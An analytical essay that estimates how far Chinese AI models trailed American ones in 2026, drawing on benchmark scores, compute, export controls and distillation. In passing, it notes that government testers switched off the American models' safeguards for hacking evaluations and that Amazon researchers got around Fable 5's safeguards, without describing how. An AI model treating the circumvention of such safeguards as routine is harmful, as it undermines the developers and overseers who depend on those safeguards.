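| **Overall score** | | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and came within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. In the overall score, where 200 points triple the odds, V4 finished 460 points below GPT-5.5, so on a typical task GPT-5.5 had

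3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

times V4's odds of success. V4 was only 51 points above GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and that difference is within the margins of error.

GPT-5.5 and V4 may also be less close in mathematics than their scores suggest. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and V4 scored 96%. Those scores are odds of 99 to 1 and 24 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer were about four times V4's. The ratio is similar on PortBench, at 4.5, although the scores there are 34 points apart instead of three. The SMT ratio is unreliable because it depends on a handful of wrong answers, and the two models tied on PUMaC. But when all good models get nearly every question right, a test can't show whether two of them are close.

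On DeepSeek's list of benchmarks, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's list, it looked about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list in advance, so it did not choose tests because V4 did badly on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so it is unlikely that CAISI set the model up wrongly. The two sets of results therefore differ mostly because they come from different tests.

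### Whether anyone can check the result

Nobody outside CAISI can verify the PortBench scores. When CAISI published the evaluation, it had not released the tasks, and it said it would describe PortBench and its method in more detail later. CAISI also has an institutional interest in whether Chinese models are catching up, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips. A skeptic could reasonably discount the private tests altogether.

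Secrecy also makes held-out tests useful, so a better question is whether the gap remains on tests that anyone can run. CAISI had used only established benchmarks of that kind to measure capability when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Four of its eight results, all given as percentages, show the pattern.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
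|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |

On exam questions, R1 scored within about two points of a model released more than six months later, but it solved fewer than a quarter as many hacking tasks. K2 Thinking narrowed the gap in programming and slightly beat GPT-5 on SMT, but it was still far behind at hacking. Judged by MMLU-Pro alone, all four models would look about equally good.

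The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar result for V4, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his AI newsletter post *On Kimi K3*. In the institute's simulated attack on a company network, V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new. Britain is an American ally, but its testers work separately from CAISI, so the eight-month lag is harder to dismiss as a product of CAISI's private tests.

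### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI estimates a somewhat shorter lag. On its Capabilities Index, which scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points, according to Epoch AI. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so points correspond only loosely to months.

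Because the frontier advances in steps, two models of nearly the same ability can have lags of four months and eight months. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, scored 149.9, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, two weeks later, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and the next big step up was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, in November. Counting back to the first American model that scored higher, GLM-5.1 was eight months behind and K2.6 was five. A difference of 1.7 points changed the lag by three months, even though Epoch AI's interval for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes GLM-5.1's score.

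DeepSeek's earlier models also scored well on this index without leading it. R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 141.0 eleven days later. V3's March 2025 update scored 136.5, well above GPT-4o's November 2024 version at 129.8. Mowshowitz estimates that DeepSeek was roughly eight months behind when R1 came out, though it had matched some key aspects of the leading models sooner by following their developers closely. He thinks R1 seemed better than it was partly because DeepSeek released it just before a series of American models.

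### Kimi K3's uneven results

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared on 16 July 2026, came closer to the top than DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 on its Intelligence Index and DeepSeek-V4 Pro 44. K3 was level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and behind only Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.

K3 was also the first Chinese model to top a ranking of website code by human preference. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its rating as 1,679 and Fable 5's as 1,631. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 48-point lead means voters prefer K3's work about 57% of the time. But the same article reports that K3 solved about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%.

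The British and American institutes jointly tested K3's hacking ability within a week of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on two tasks. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it for about 20.

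The other task was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models did so in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary, and they estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary OpenAI or Anthropic customers would see a smaller gap between those models and K3. Distillation from a model that refuses hacking tasks could explain some of K3's weakness at them, but not its low score on FrontierMath.

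K3 had both strong and weak results on public and private tests. It came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks private, so leaked questions can't explain that result. K3's weaknesses are more noticeable in problems that need long, exact reasoning than in office work or web design.

### Whether China had caught up

Some people took K3 as proof that the American lead was over. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), published on launch day, quoted Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who thought the American laboratories were "clearly worried". It also warned that early benchmarks and popular demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability. Another Axios piece claimed that China had "just erased America's AI lead". Mowshowitz criticizes that piece, which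 he says relied on a single ranking by user votes.

Some evidence supports the claim that the cheap models match the frontier. Only two companies had a model that scored higher than K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, and K3 scored above every model from Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. K3 was also arguably the best model available for building websites.

Mowshowitz estimates that K3 is at least four months behind the frontier, and his best guess is six. He notes that it was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, and that alone implies a lag of more than three months. A preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index placed K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If that score is right, K3 was a bigger model that arrived about when expected.

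He also thinks K3's benchmark scores overstate its practical ability, partly because Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort. That setting lets a model write far more reasoning before it answers, so the scores partly reflect extra computation that users pay for with each query.

Others who tried K3 reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, who works for a competitor, OpenAI, found it about as good in programming sessions as the best public models of early 2026. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that its pre-training was about eight months behind the frontier, judging by the mathematics it could do without writing out its reasoning, and that its post-training was closer. These estimates are informal, but they agree fairly well with one another and with Epoch AI's seven-month average. K3 has caught up in a few kinds of work, but not overall.

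### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the American models of late 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It is the same size as K3 but differs in its post-training, as Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 55, while K3 scored 44 on the same version. K3's July score of 57 isn't comparable because it came from an earlier, easier version of the index.

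Almost all of the improvement was in tasks where the model uses tools over many steps. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming through a command line, the score rose from 13% to 67%, the highest of any model. Scores rose much less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (47% to 52%), and on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems (23% to 25%). Within three months, more post-training can evidently make a model much better at multi-step tasks while improving its physics only slightly.

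Four days after K3.1 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, in which private questions or answers account for 60% of the weight. Until then, K3.1 Pro had been three points behind the leader. In version 5 it scored 46, which was 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5's 58.

The American companies then pulled further ahead. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, five points more than its predecessor and second only to Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third place with 61, Artificial Analysis reported. K3.1 Pro was therefore about 15 points behind second place at the start of December. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar order on 206 very hard professional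 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%, so no Chinese model on the list scored higher.

Rankings by user preference show a smaller gap. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports the Arena's general ranking for 16 to 22 November, in which Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, K3 was 22nd with 1,488 and K3.1 Pro was 29th with 1,482. Those ratings imply that voters prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to K3.1 Pro only about 56% of the time. K3.1 Pro, the newer Kimi model, scores slightly below K3 here but ranks above it in the Arena's separate ranking of long agent tasks, where 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) has it 13th overall and first among open models. Most everyday requests are probably too easy to separate models of this quality, so voters judge style instead.

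The shortest published lag for any of these models is 93 days. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) takes this figure from a separate Artificial Analysis index that tracks progress over time, but does not name the American model. The figure is weak evidence by itself, but it could be true even with a 15-point gap. The leading score rose by at least four points in the three weeks after version 5 appeared, so a model three months behind could also be many points below the leader.

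### How much tuning to benchmarks explains

K3.1 Pro's deficit jumped when more of the index became private, but the new tests in version 5 were also harder, and the published weights suggest that difficulty mattered more. The jump is therefore not strong evidence that Moonshot had tuned the model to benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already added private tests in September "to prevent gaming", and dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had little room left to improve on it.

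Artificial Analysis says the gap was widest on two tests. One is HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, where Opus 5.5 scored 68% and K3.1 Pro 37%. The other is Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research tasks, where Opus 5.5 scored 59% and K3.1 Pro 34%. They carry 10% and 15% of the weight, so together they contribute

31 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.15 ≈ 6.9

of the 12 points. Neither can belong to the private 60%, because four other tests that the firm describes as private already make up 55%. Moonshot knew about its weakness in science, too. Its own launch table gave K3.1 Pro 38.1 on an early version of Terminal-Bench-Science and GPT-6 Astra 68.1.

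The results on HLE-Diamond are harder to explain without some tuning. On the original exam, Opus 5.5 scored 61% and K3.1 Pro 52%. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, and removing flawed questions should help a model that knows the subject. Opus 5.5 gained seven points, but K3.1 Pro lost 15, as one would expect if K3.1 Pro had learned answers to the original questions, including wrong ones. The drop could also be innocent, because half of the new set tests factual knowledge and K3.1 Pro may know fewer facts.

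Programming results are another hint of tuning. K3.1 Pro led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test released later, K3.1 Pro scored at most 28%, because that was the top score for an open model, set by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Opus 5.5 scored 46%. However, FrontierCode measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the change, which is a stricter standard than whether the program works. Some of the contrast between the two tests could therefore reflect untidy code instead of tuning.

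### How a small score gap can hide a large compute gap

Two models can score almost the same after very different amounts of training. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 146.5 and xAI's Grok 4 a score of 147.4. It lists their training compute as 4.2 × 10²⁴ and 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a roughly 120-fold difference, though it marks the Grok 4 figure as speculative. V3.2 also came out five months later, so it benefited from newer methods. GPT-5 outscored both with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which suggests that much of the 120-fold difference was due to inefficiency at xAI.

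A modest difference in scores can represent a lot of compute, even between equally efficient laboratories. The table converts K3.1 Pro's deficit on both versions of Artificial Analysis's index into the extra compute Moonshot would need to close the gap. It uses the two slopes from the MIT regression, 0.789 for all models and 0.467 for large ones, and treats the index scores as percentages of tasks solved.

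| Index version | K3.1 Pro | Leader | Extra compute needed, slope 0.789 | Extra compute needed, slope 0.467 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 55 | 58 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 46 | 58 | 4.1 times | 11 times |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the index is a weighted mixture of tests and the slopes come from exam questions that older models answered. But the estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests. If Moonshot had a tenth of the leader's training compute, better methods, later timing and distillation would together have made up for a factor of five to seven of that gap on version 4.3. On version 5 they would have made up for a factor of 2.4 at most, and for nothing with the flatter slope.

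The calculation also leaves out the computation a model does while answering. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete version 4.3 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models. Longer reasoning can substitute for some training, so Moonshot's training may look more efficient than it is because users pay for the extra computation when the model answers.

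## Whether the contributions can be separated

Better research, ordinary progress and distillation can all make up for missing compute, and a benchmark score reflects only their combined effect. Separating their contributions requires knowing how each laboratory would have done with more chips or without a teacher model. American export controls allow a comparison because they changed the supply of chips from outside the laboratories, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

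### How the controls divided the laboratories

The export controls restricted chips by country rather than at random, and Chinese laboratories differ from American ones in more than chips. They have much less money. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, Gulf investors have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu AI and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips even if Washington had allowed every sale. Their data also differ. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes a Chinese team that tried local data vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the trouble. If that team's model scores badly, outsiders may wrongly blame a shortage of chips.

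The export controls also left Chinese laboratories with some access to advanced chips. DeepSeek ran early trials for R1 on A100 chips, which the October 2022 rules barred from export to China. DeepSeek or its parent fund must have bought them before the ban or found a way around it. Until October 2023, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, which does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk adds that other Chinese laboratories have relied on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips rented from cloud companies abroad.

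Chip smuggling does little to distort comparisons of final training runs, because outsiders can calculate V4-Pro's training compute from its active parameters and training tokens, whether the chips were legal or smuggled. But they can infer the compute used for experiments only from spending or the number of chips. A laboratory with hidden chips could run many more experiments than its official supply allows, and the better methods it found would look like the result of talent.

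Chips were still scarce. When DeepSeek released V4, it told customers that a shortage of high-end compute limited the Pro version's service, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei shipped its new systems in volume. So the controls probably did reduce Chinese compute, which the natural experiment depends on. But the size of the reduction varied between laboratories, and American rules were not the only reason. ChinaTalk writes that DeepSeek was under more pressure than any other laboratory to prove that Chinese-made chips could do the job.

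### Laboratories that learn from one another

Compute-poor laboratories get some of the benefit of their rivals' compute, so comparing the two groups is like running a drug trial in which the placebo patients get some of the drug. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, returning researchers, espionage and help from American models.

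*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open models. Methods spread within China too, since DeepSeek has lost core researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi.

Because of this borrowing, the comparison can show how well one laboratory does with few chips while others spend heavily, but not how well it would do if everyone spent less, since the laboratory would then have weaker models to learn from and fewer results to copy. The comparison is therefore more useful to a company setting its own budget than to a government considering a limit on everyone's compute. tilmanr and Schaeffer raise a version of the government's question when they ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down.

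### Failures that go uncounted

V3 became famous because it was good. Laboratories that worked under the same limits and produced mediocre models got little attention, and leaving them out makes scarcity look more productive than it was. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten laboratories have equally good methods, but luck makes the efficiency of their models vary with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the luckiest laboratory will look

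2^1.54 ≈ 2.9

times as efficient as a typical one. With a standard deviation of 4.3, which is what the MIT regression implies for models from a single developer, the factor is above nine. Luck is a poor explanation for a laboratory that succeeds repeatedly, as DeepSeek has. But Moonshot became one of the standard examples only after it had produced a strong model, so the choice of examples still favors successes.

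Even a successful laboratory has failures that its published figures leave out. 36Kr reported a training failure at DeepSeek in mid-2025, when the company was moving its training software to Huawei's Ascend chips. An insider told 36Kr that people at the company also disagreed about the direction of training, and that it was hard to reach a compromise with Liang's demands. ChinaTalk concludes that the effort to use Chinese chips probably led to the failure and delayed V4 by months. The evidence for that is thin, because it comes from unnamed insiders and nobody has published the size of the run.

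The failure could bias estimates of DeepSeek's efficiency in either direction. If the failed run used as much compute as V4-Pro's pre-training, V4-Pro took about twice the compute that its size and training text imply, and DeepSeek was less efficient than it seems. But the delay also made V4 look further behind, so more of its efficiency looks like ordinary progress.

### An illustrative decomposition

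The following calculation is only an illustration with round numbers. Suppose a follower matches a leader's model eight months later with a tenth of the training compute. The factor of ten then has to come from three sources:

10 = general progress × distillation × the follower's own research.

General progress is what any competent laboratory would have gained by training eight months later. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, that gain is a factor of 3^(8/12) ≈ 2.1. If it falls tenfold, the factor is 10^(8/12) ≈ 4.6. Suppose distillation also reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four, or not at all if the follower had no teacher model. The table shows the factor left for the follower's own research.

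| Yearly fall in compute | General progress over eight months | Left with no distillation | Left after a twofold saving | Left after a fourfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10-fold | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

If the remainder is 2.4, the follower's methods are much better than the leader's, even after allowing for the later date and the teacher. If it is 1.1, they are about equally good. If it is 0.5, the follower's methods would need about twice as much compute as the leader's to reach the same score, so its contribution is negative on a logarithmic scale. The inputs behind all three values are defensible. The 2.4 is also smaller than the 2.9 that luck alone could produce in the best of ten laboratories.

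Comparing two real models gives an equally unclear result. CAISI judged V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 6.8 times V4-Pro's pre-training compute. Starting from 6.8 instead of 10, the remainders after distillation are 1.6 and 0.8 at the slower rate of progress and 0.7 and 0.4 at the faster one. Only one of the four, 1.6, puts DeepSeek's research ahead of OpenAI's. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, however, V4 looked about as good as models only two months old, so general progress would explain much less of the difference in compute.

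More exact inputs would not separate the contributions, because the three factors overlap. The tenfold rate from Epoch AI's essay covers better data as well as better algorithms, and the essay treats distillation as one source of better data. Using that rate and then dividing by a factor for distillation may therefore count the same saving twice. If the rate already includes all of the saving from distillation, the remainder is 2.2. General progress also includes some of DeepSeek's own inventions, since other laboratories adopt its published methods and the studies that estimate the rate include its models. The developer effects in the MIT regression can't separate the factors either, because they also include whatever a company gained from a teacher model.

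### Retraining old and new methods at equal compute

Controlled experiments avoid much of this trouble, because researchers can change one ingredient and hold the others fixed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained three kinds of model from scratch on the same web text. One was a modern transformer. Another was a "retro" transformer, in which they returned four components, such as the way the model encodes word positions, to roughly their 2017 form. The last was an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. They tuned each kind separately, trained it at a dozen or more sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results:

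error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the error that would remain even with a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. Extra compute reduces the error faster when α is larger. The fitted values of α were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two transformers have nearly the same α, so the refinements made since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The LSTM's α is much smaller, so the transformer's advantage over it grows with scale. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high error level to 29-fold at a lower one.

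The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a 2023 training budget, and combined the result with estimates from other papers:

352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and text) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400.

The paper's exact total is 3,360, and the two large changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The total of over 20,000 that Epoch AI quotes comes from an earlier version of the paper and a larger budget. The extrapolation is fragile because the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the transformer's α and the LSTM's were a quarter larger or smaller.

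V3 and its American rivals all benefit from both large changes, so only the factor of 2.6 is relevant to the differences between them. That factor includes the saving from mixture-of-experts designs, which the team took from other papers and did not test. The study suggests that the publicly known refinements up to 2023 that it covers would give one laboratory a two- to threefold advantage over another that used none of them. The study can't show whether DeepSeek's methods are better than OpenAI's, because nobody outside OpenAI can retrain a model with OpenAI's methods.

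The experiments also cast doubt on decompositions that multiply separate savings. Multiplying the savings measured for each change from the LSTM to the modern transformer gives an expected 21.7-fold saving. Together, the changes saved 7.9-fold, or two-thirds as much on a logarithmic scale. If general progress and distillation overlap to the same degree, they explain a factor of about 7 instead of 18.6, even assuming tenfold yearly progress and a fourfold saving from distillation. The remainder would then rise from 0.5 to 1.4, which would make the follower's research better than the leader's instead of worse.

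Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of methods and data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a published collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Again the savings did not multiply. Making both changes cut compute 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), less than the 44-fold that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give.

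If data matters this much, a teacher that supplies good data could help more than a clever architecture. But most of the collections were filtered web pages, and Patel and Han did not test text written by other models. Their largest runs also used only about 1/330,000 of V3's training compute, and they expect careful filtering to matter less in big models. A year earlier, Beren Millidge argued that data was important in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). But Millidge also saw signs that architecture had begun to contribute more, and gave DeepSeek's compressed attention as an example.

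### Different compute under the same rules

Comparing companies within China would hold export rules constant, and salaries and local data roughly constant. Alibaba and ByteDance can spend far more on chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot. Several smaller companies have still overtaken ByteDance's models, which should not happen if compute decides the ranking. ByteDance's reported ban on distillation complicates that comparison, and outsiders rarely know how much compute a company puts into each model. Zhipu AI and MiniMax would be easier to study because they are listed and now have to publish accounts, but two companies are a very small sample.

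Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. As of 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Amazon has far more chips than China's Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and is not limited by export rules, so plentiful hardware does not guarantee a short lag. However, Amazon rents much of its hardware to customers and may have trained Ergo on a small part of it.

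### Training with and without a teacher

Distillation should be the easiest contribution to isolate. Researchers could take a fully documented open model such as Olmo 3 and train it once with text written by stronger models and once with the same amount of human writing instead. For a model of 7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, each run would take

6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.

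At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, that is about 34,000 GPU-hours, or $68,000 at $2 an hour. Finding text that no model has influenced is the hard part. AI-written answers have spread across the web since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training text contained some. The version without a teacher would need older pages, so it would also know less about recent events.

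DeepSeek came closest to this experiment when it trained one Qwen2.5 model with R1 as its teacher and another by reinforcement learning alone. But that comparison covers only post-training, so we can infer little from it about how much a teacher helps a model trained from scratch.

### What happens when teachers are withheld

When a company restricts access to its best model, followers lose the chance to distill it but keep the same chips. If distillation is the core of Chinese strategy, as some American officials say, Chinese progress should then falter. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Millidge does not expect it to slow substantially, because Millidge considers frontier models' answers a very efficient way to start a model off on reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

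Anthropic's strongest models were unavailable to the public for two periods in 2026. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would disable both for all customers but keep its other models available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, as Bove (2026)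 also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations.

The June suspension was too short to be a good test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counts 37 days from the release of Fable 5 to that of Kimi K3. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 of those days, which left Moonshot about 18 days to use it. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. At that pace, 18 days would yield 11.5 million exchanges. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, that is about 115 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training. Moonshot could also have used Opus 4.8 throughout.

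The restriction on Mythos Preview lasted longer, with nine weeks between its announcement and Fable 5's release. If followers needed the best model as a teacher, their lag should have grown in the summer and autumn, but there is no clear sign that it did. K3 fell on Epoch AI's existing trend line for Chinese models, and Raschka's figure of 93 days for K3.1 Pro is well below the eight months that CAISI found for V4 in April. However, these lags come from different tests and laboratories, and publicly available models kept improving in the meantime. A restricted model may also be missing from public rankings, in which case the measured lag understates how far followers are behind the frontier.

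A larger lag would also be hard to interpret, because three possible causes are affecting the same companies at the same time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the prospect of a lag of up to nine months and cited export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

Comparing one model's performance across subjects would be a better test, because the student's chips and researchers are the same for every subject. When Fable 5 blocks a request that looks like hacking, Anthropic passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a student can learn less about hacking from Fable 5 than about most other subjects. K3's weakness at hacking fits that pattern, but its weakness on FrontierMath does not, and one student and two subjects are too few to support a conclusion. Researchers could repeat the comparison with other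 students and teachers whenever a company changes what its model will answer, without needing to know how many chips anyone has.
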